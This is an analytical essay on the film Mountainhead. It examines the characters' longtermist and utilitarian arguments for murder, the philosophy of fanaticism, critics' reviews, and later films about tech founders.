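Randall appeals to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. When Souper points out that he has misapplied it, Randall replies, "I take Kant really fucking seriously!" (quoted in SFist, *Mountainhead on HBO Draws Eerie Parallels to Zizzian Cult*, 2025). Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and never to treat a person merely as a means. A rule that lets people kill anyone who obstructs their survival fails both requirements, and would let others kill Randall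 if he obstructed theirs. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

Venis responds by praising utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. According to In Review Online, Randall agrees even more fiercely. Venis argues that killing a decelerationist might save billions of future lives, and Randall adds that trillions of future uploads would resent Jeff's interference. They readily treat these future people as real, which is odd because they had earlier agreed that the eight billion people already alive were "obviously not" as real as themselves.

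Armstrong told Hypebeast that men like the film's tech billionaires use philosophers as "another set of brand names" to support what they already want. He needed the audience to find the scene believable from the start, because each man has to persuade his friends.

### A trillion lives against one

The figures below are an illustration and do not come from the film. Suppose that a trillion people could one day live as uploads, and that killing Jeff has a one-in-a-billion chance of making this happen when it otherwise wouldn't. To find the expected value, multiply the number of lives by the probability:

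1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives

Murdering Jeff would end one life, so it would save 999 lives on balance. But it might also wreck the project, perhaps by sending Venis to prison. The table shows how the result changes with different guesses.

| Chance that the murder secures the uploads | Chance that it prevents them | Net expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | None | +999 |
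| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | −1 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | −1,001 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | None | −0.9 |

Nobody could measure these chances, so whoever makes up the numbers also determines the conclusion. The same method could justify killing Venis, because his fakes are bringing down the governments and markets that an uploading project would need. The method also counts people who never come to exist as lives lost, which many philosophers reject.

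Real thinkers have published similar calculations. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because it may contain a vast number of lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom considered an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives and gave it only a 1% chance of being right. He still concluded that a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than a billion lives today. The scene is a fair criticism of this style of argument, in which a large enough future can outweigh almost anything in the present.

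If one accepts the trillions of potential lives, however, Bostrom's argument favours the decels rather than Randall. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that delaying technology prevents enormous numbers of potential lives, but that extinction would prevent all of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The Brewsters combine the longtermists' numbers with the accelerationists' hurry, even though the two camps are often opponents. Andreessen puts "existential risk" first on his list of bad ideas, and Jezos and bayeslord criticise the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. Venis also sneers at people who solve malaria, although malaria nets are among effective altruists' favourite causes.

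Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The label is a poor guide to what each group believes, but a billionaire can still borrow ideas from several of them. For example, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, notes that Elon Musk endorsed a longtermist book by William MacAskill.

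In that book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that naive calculations that justify harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), warns readers against abandoning integrity because the stakes are high, since one person doing so could discredit the whole cause. Both books came out before FTX collapsed, so these warnings were not a response to the scandal.

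What MacAskill and Ord wrote evidently didn't restrain Bankman-Fried. In 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would repeatedly take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. After ten rounds, the chance that anything remained would be about one in 840. The film's caricature is therefore unfair to MacAskill and Ord's writing, but less so to what a prominent follower did with similar ideas.

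Philosophers also worry about this problem with tiny probabilities, which they call fanaticism. Anyone who always maximises expected value must give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. In "Pascal's mugging", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward. However little you believe him, he can raise the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

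One could avoid this recklessness by ignoring chances below some threshold, or by capping how much any outcome can be worth. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any such theory must sometimes pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or else rank options inconsistently. Risking one's own money on a tiny chance of an enormous gain is still quite different from killing someone else for that chance.

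SFist compares the Brewsters to the Zizians, a small offshoot of the Bay Area's Rationalist movement. Some of the group's associates faced murder charges in 2025. The comparison shows that people with unusual beliefs about AI can face such charges, but it is not evidence that anyone decided to kill on the basis of this arithmetic.

Randall's cancer gives him a simpler reason to want Jeff dead. He would presumably be less persuaded by the argument about the trillions if it required his own death. Venis and Souper also stand to gain from the murder.

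Their behaviour afterwards also suggests that they were never motivated by concern for trillions of people. They spare Jeff in return for a contract, even though by their own calculation he would still threaten a trillion people.

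## How critics judged the film as satire of Silicon Valley

Most critics thought Armstrong had captured how tech billionaires talk. They disagreed about whether he understood the men themselves, and some doubted that anyone could still satirise them. Fortune described the early reviews as mixed, with critics complaining about thin characters but praising what the film gets right about the dangers of Silicon Valley ideology.

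### Exaggeration or transcription

According to Carnegie Council, Slate's headline for Sam Adams's review called the film "Less a Satire Than a Documentary". Now TV, a British streaming service, listed it as "factual", which Prospect's *No Succession* (2025) attributes to a mistake. Goldberg, in the column that Portside reprinted, praises the film's accuracy more seriously. She hears a blithe confidence in tech podcasts that the rules of computer coding apply to human society, and she thinks Armstrong captures this tone "with uncanny precision". She also enjoyed seeing the absurdities of the news turned into comedy.

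Other critics found the film too accurate to be funny. The Quint's *Mountainhead Review* says Armstrong barely had to invent anything, and The Nightly calls the film a horror movie. Cooke (2025), in *Mountainhead is a tech-bro horror show*, jokes that its dystopia could arrive in about six hours.

Glenn Kenny, on RogerEbert.com, points out that Armstrong's banter is much more literate than the way real tech billionaires talk, and that the film would otherwise be a bore. Armstrong seems to have copied their attitude closely but improved the dialogue, so calling the film a "documentary" makes the real men sound more articulate than they are.

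Prospect thinks Armstrong exaggerated too much. It accepts that the air of unreality is deliberate, but argues that the constant buzzwords and lack of lucid moments make the men easy to dismiss as caricatures. It compares the tone to *Don't Look Up*, Netflix's blunt satire about a comet heading for Earth. It also regrets the lack of anyone like Cousin Greg, the awkward outsider in *Succession*, through whom the audience could see the others more clearly. Jeff partly fills that role, but In Review Online finds him the least effective of the four because he spends much of the film pointing out that insane things are insane.

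Critics also complained that reality had already outdone the film. Berman (2025) argues in *With Mountainhead, the Creator of Succession Targets a Group That's Beyond Satire* that tech leaders now state their bizarre ideas so openly that they have "no masks of civility left to tear off". She thinks Armstrong has little more insight into them than anyone who has spent years reading the same headlines. Katya Grishakova, in The Metropolitan Review's *Model Collapse*, lists what happened while Armstrong was making the film, including American threats against Canada and Greenland and a market crash that a presidential post reversed. Musk appeared in the Oval Office with a black eye the day before the premiere, and less than a week later he fell out with Trump in public.

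Kalder (2025), in the online magazine UnHerd, finds the characters dull compared with real tech figures. Kalder contrasts Randall, who misquotes philosophers, with Peter Thiel, who travels the world lecturing on the Antichrist. Souper owns a meditation app, whereas the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson spends $2 million a year trying not to die. Kalder adds that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, used to burn effigies of misaligned AI at company meetings.

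In *Atlas Would Have Shrugged at 'Mountainhead'*, M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and former venture capitalist, agrees that the real story is more ridiculous, and concludes that Armstrong should have played it almost entirely straight. He would have toned everything down by about 80%. His complaint is compatible with Kalder's, although their advice sounds opposite, because Siegler objects mainly to the wild plot and Kalder to the ordinary people in it.

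In an NPR review published by Michigan Public, Linda Holmes gives the best reply to the claim that these men are beyond satire. She compares the film to "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone can already see that the emperor is naked. The joke is on him for being a dope, and it doesn't depend on exposing a secret. Berman herself praises Armstrong for something she could not have got from the headlines. He leaves viewers to work out how Jeff can keep berating Venis about deaths that Jeff could help prevent.

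Two publications soon found the film dated, for nearly opposite reasons. The Carnegie Council thought real events had already moved on to something like the aftermath of what the film depicts. Walsh, of the World Socialist Web Site, thought Armstrong had overrated the billionaires' strength, because millions of people had since protested against Trump and Musk.

### Whether the men believe what they say

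In Review Online finds no substance behind the characters' jargon. The Brewsters want to abolish the nation-state but haven't settled on a replacement, and Venis has no particular reason to expect his technology to bring peace. The reviewer traces this way of thinking to Sam Bankman-Fried's dismissal of Shakespeare, which Michael Lewis quotes in *Going Infinite*. Bankman-Fried reasoned that perhaps ten million Europeans could read in Shakespeare's time, compared with more than a billion people in the West today, so the greatest writer was unlikely to have been born in 1564.

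Bankman-Fried's figures would put the odds at about a hundred to one against the greatest writer being from Shakespeare's time, if every literate person had an equal chance of being the greatest. He treats this starting estimate as nearly conclusive, although the plays are available as evidence. The reviewer sees the same habit in the murder scene, where the men need a calculation to justify an evil act before they commit it. The reviewer leaves open whether they are fooling each other or themselves.

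Suderman (2025), in *Mountainhead Is a Shallow Satire of Tech Billionaires*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames the film's emptiness on Armstrong. He thinks Armstrong set out to show that billionaires don't understand ordinary people but revealed his own failure to understand billionaires. Suderman says that anyone who listens to an interview with a real tech billionaire will find far more philosophical conviction, and a "depth of unsettling weirdness" that deserves satire. He thinks the film never engages with it and has all four men talk in the same shallow way.

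Suderman is right that the real doctrines are more developed than the Brewsters' versions. Srinivasan, for example, has thought about how a network state would gain recognition, while the Brewsters just pick countries. But Suderman doesn't name an interview or describe any convictions, so readers have to take his word for it. Kalder does give examples, but burning an effigy shows strangeness more than depth.

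Armstrong seems to think the real tech billionaires are sincere. "I think they think that their philosophical approach can solve any problem," he told Goldberg in the column on Portside, adding that he found this amusing and scary. Randall also seems to be sincere, but to have misunderstood the doctrine he believes in.

Prospect also takes the Brewsters to be sincere. Its explanation is that unlikely success with one product has convinced them that every ambitious vision is inevitable, and that dreaming about the future lets them avoid guilt and fear in the present. This at least partly answers Suderman's complaint that the film contains no psychology.

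Grishakova argues in The Metropolitan Review that the men have fallen for ideas that no evidence could refute, even though they aren't stupid. Her examples are weak. People could test whether Mars is habitable by trying to live there, and philosophers still dispute whether a computer could be conscious, although she treats the question as settled. A better example is Randall's summary of Hegel, which she quotes as "Fuck! What? Cool!", meaning that people are first appalled by an innovation, then reconsider it, and finally accept it. On this theory, horror at a massacre is the first stage of accepting it, so no amount of bloodshed could persuade Randall that something has gone wrong.

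### Money, power and the system behind them

Carnegie Council sees the men's philosophy as cover for their main motives, power and self-preservation. It considers the film an accessible version of the debate about longtermism. In its view, talk of "eternal comfort for trillions" distracts from the billionaires' luxuries, the people who die along the way and the resources that others need now. It also expects that only a privileged few would ever benefit.

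In Review Online disagrees with Carnegie Council about the men's motives. It argues that they already have practically unlimited money and influence, and that their real problem is not knowing what to do with either. The film supports Carnegie Council's reading more, since Randall and Souper both care intensely about their rank. But the ideology isn't only a cover for selfish motives. Randall gains nothing from Jeff's death unless uploading works, so his selfish motive depends on a transhumanist belief.

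In her Michigan Public review, Holmes plays down both the men and their ideas. She says Armstrong's cruellest stroke is "how unremarkable they are in every way except that they are rich". She thinks the real danger is that they can't learn, because money protects them from consequences, they believe the rules of history don't apply to them, and nobody they listen to will tell them the truth. Venis's staff, for example, only pretend to find his misspelled post funny.

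Kalder finds this kind of deflation reassuring but probably wrong. He says Armstrong has made the billionaires lonely losers, much like the flatmates in *Peep Show*, the British sitcom Armstrong co-wrote. "What if they're winners?" Kalder asks. He suggests that winning so much for so long has changed their personalities in ways the rest of us can hardly grasp. Perhaps it has, but Holmes describes a way this could happen without their being geniuses.

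Walsh, writing for WSWS, objects that Armstrong sometimes seems "starstruck". He argues that tech fortunes owe more to scientific, economic and political processes than to their owners' vision. He quotes a 1999 WSWS article, according to which Windows became the standard more through sharp marketing and business connections, such as Bill Gates's early relationship with IBM, than through technical merit. Because the film gives no such history, Walsh thinks viewers may conclude that the men got rich through aggression and charisma.

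He also wants Armstrong to ask why billionaires own AI at all, when it could improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people. In his view the film "deplores but accepts the existing economic framework". ImpactAlpha, an investing publication, similarly complains that the film makes the rise of the tech elite look inevitable. Holmes can't see an obvious way to take their power away either, apart from "a well-timed avalanche". But Armstrong can show the men getting away with everything without approving of it, and viewers may leave angrier than if he had punished them.

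Suderman, a libertarian, and Walsh, a socialist, both wanted to know more about how the billionaires got rich. Suderman wanted the particular circumstances, and Walsh wanted the social history behind their fortunes. They would presumably like very different answers, but the film explains little beyond Randall's early investment in Venis. Prospect wanted to see more of the people who work for the billionaires. It contrasts the film with Naomi Alderman's novel *The Future* (2023), in which assistants use a fake system for predicting disasters to trick their bosses onto a remote island. Prospect finds that ending too neat, but thinks Armstrong missed a chance to place some hope in another generation and class.

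Kalder also objects to the film's politics. He considers its fear of misinformation conventional and thinks it overlooks the danger of the remedy, because whoever decides what AI may show people could distort reality too. The film does touch on this danger, though, since Jeff refuses to sell Bilter partly because he doesn't trust Venis with it, and Venis gets it anyway at the end. Armstrong doesn't explore what Venis would do with a tool for certifying the truth, but he doesn't present the outcome as a happy one.

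### Comedy and drama

The Guardian called the film "an insufferable disappointment" in the headline of Adrian Horton's review, according to Carnegie Council. Vulture, quoted by SFist, says the film can feel "like nails on a chalkboard" because it never lets up. It says comedies about the rich, such as *The White Lotus* and *The Menu*, usually let audiences enjoy the luxury as well as the misery, while *Mountainhead* offers no such pleasures.

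Michigan Public's reviewer, Holmes, enjoyed the film much more. She calls *Succession* a tragedy with dark humour, and thinks viewers expecting something similar should instead compare the film with *The Thick of It* and *In the Loop*, the brutal political comedies on which Armstrong also worked. She admires how well he writes bad jokes for good comic actors, so that Carell is very funny playing Randall, who is "hopelessly, painfully not".

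Most critics compared the film with *Succession*. Berman notes that the series had three and a half seasons to develop its characters before they swung a presidential election, while the film has under two hours to introduce four men and an apocalypse. Prospect says the series' indictment of the Roy family's class was stronger because viewers could sympathise with one Roy and loathe another, then change their minds moments later. Cooke finds the Brewsters too cold to enjoy fully, even by the Roys' standards.

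Coyle notes that *Succession* is about family, while *Mountainhead* is about male friendship. In The Metropolitan Review, Grishakova observes that the hugs are awkward and the yells of delight contrived, as if the men were imitating the friendships they think ordinary people have. The actors therefore have to play men who are acting, and let their insecurity and despair show through. The characterisation may sometimes seem flat because the characters themselves are performing badly.

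In Review Online compares the film to *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy in which a rogue American general sets off a nuclear war. Both films show an apocalypse from the viewpoint of the people causing it. The reviewer thinks Kubrick brings his many plot strands together in one ending, while Armstrong drops several, such as Souper's presidency of Argentina. Sexual impotence is a theme throughout Kubrick's film. Apart from Randall's fear of death, the reviewer finds no equivalent in *Mountainhead*, only general disdain for the characters. The reviewer also finds Jeff's predicament less funny than that of Mandrake, the nervous RAF officer who tries to talk Kubrick's general out of the attack.

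*Dr. Strangelove* is about 15 minutes shorter than *Mountainhead*, so lack of time can't fully explain what critics found missing. But Kubrick's characters are hardly rounded, and few people mind. Some of the disappointment probably comes from expecting the creator of *Succession* to make a drama about people, when *Mountainhead* is a farce about ideas.

Several reviewers blamed the film's weaknesses on its rushed production. In Review Online called the boast about how quickly it was made "also a confession" and said Armstrong seemed to scramble for an ending. But he had the ending from early on, so any scrambling was over how to reach it. Splice Today saw no sign of shabby work and praised the film for not preaching.

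Critics disagreed about which half was better. Cooke prefers the first, and the NZ Herald review complains that the murder plot turns a satire about real fears into slapstick. In Review Online finds the first half haphazard but likes the later scenes in which men of high principle discover that killing someone is difficult. WSWS criticizes both halves, saying that an outsider will struggle to follow the jargon in the first 30 or 40 minutes and that the murder plot is comical but neither convincing nor illuminating.

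Grishakova didn't laugh at the murder plot, and she found it chilling that the men chase Jeff around the house chanting "Khashoggi!", after the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. She also couldn't see why Jeff would make small talk at breakfast instead of fleeing. Her objection is fair as psychology, but the breakfast makes sense as satire because the men treat attempted murder as a rough stage in a negotiation, and Jeff turns out to be enough like them to do the same.

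3 Brothers Film's *Review: Mountainhead*, from March 2026, is one of the few reviews from long after the release, and it is kinder. It defends the film as a comedy of manners, a theatrical genre that mocks a social class through its behaviour and hypocrisy. The reviewer likes the confinement to one house and roughly one day, and thinks the characters become more interesting as they talk. He still wanted a sharper critique of transhumanism and a darker ending. He suspects Armstrong thought that ending with a return to business would condemn greed more deeply, and asks why he didn't "just cut loose and go for it".

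### Reactions from the technology industry

Few people in the technology industry seem to have reviewed the film, and AI safety researchers seem to have written even less about it. Siegler is the main exception, and he thinks "nearly none of it works". He reports that people who helped make *Silicon Valley*, HBO's comedy about a start-up, also felt that *Mountainhead* didn't work. His acquaintances outside the industry liked it more. He thinks people who know tech only from headlines see its leaders as comically compromised egomaniacs. He considers that view partly true, but says the full story is more nuanced and "far more damning".

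Insiders may notice mistakes that outsiders miss, or they may just be more easily offended. Siegler's acquaintances alone aren't enough evidence to tell which, and he admits that he has never watched *Silicon Valley* himself.

That series, which ran from 2014 to 2019, got more of a response. According to Fansplaining's *Too Big To Fail (On Television)*, people in tech often remarked on how uncomfortably sharp its parodies were. Fortune (2025) reports that Kumail Nanjiani, one of the show's stars, met Elon Musk and learned that Musk disliked it. Musk objected that the parties he went to were much cooler.

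The series *Silicon Valley* had an easier subject than *Mountainhead* in some ways. Kalder says it satirized the quirks of venture capital and avoided the larger political questions. According to The Quint, it could be light because in 2014 it was poking fun at a possible future. Its characters also failed constantly, often on the verge of success, and one chief executive tried to rename failure "pre-greatness". Venis, in *Mountainhead*, doesn't need the euphemism because his failures have so little effect on him.

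### The tech-founder films of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Hollywood had made real tech founders into villains. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) lists four films arriving at around the same time. *Artificial* is about the turmoil at OpenAI, and *Musk* is a documentary about Elon Musk. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* returns to Mark Zuckerberg, whose early career he dramatised in *The Social Network* (2010). *You Can See Everything*, by Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim, is about Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos.

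Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, says Hollywood's portrayal of the tech industry is getting darker, and The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* calls founders the villain of the moment. In Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026), the historian Joe Street says films about tech executives were young and quirky in the 2010s and have since become dark and consequential. Zeitchik (2026), in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, describes the four films as storytellers' revenge on engineers.

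*Mountainhead* belongs to the darker period and came out more than a year before these films, but that doesn't show it influenced them. Siegler suggests that growing hostility to tech may be one reason the four films arrived together, but notes that Hollywood has often released films on the same theme at around the same time, such as two about volcanoes in 1997.

The new films name their targets instead of using composite characters as Armstrong did, so the targets have more reason to respond. Sam Altman told CNBC that *Artificial*, due at Christmas, "looks like an awful movie", although he had seen only the trailer and said he supported people's creativity (Sottile, 2026, *Hollywood turns on big tech*).

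Portraying real people also gives a filmmaker the particular histories that Suderman found lacking in *Mountainhead*, but it doesn't guarantee insight. Strange (2026), in *From Elon Musk to Sam Altman, Ranking Every New Tech Founder Movie*, is badly disappointed by *The Social Reckoning*. Strange thinks Jeremy Strong, formerly of *Succession*, gets Zuckerberg's voice right but looks too old for the part and isn't on screen enough. Strange also thinks the film focuses too much on celebrating journalists to examine how technology companies shape culture, and says it seems to stop halfway through the story.
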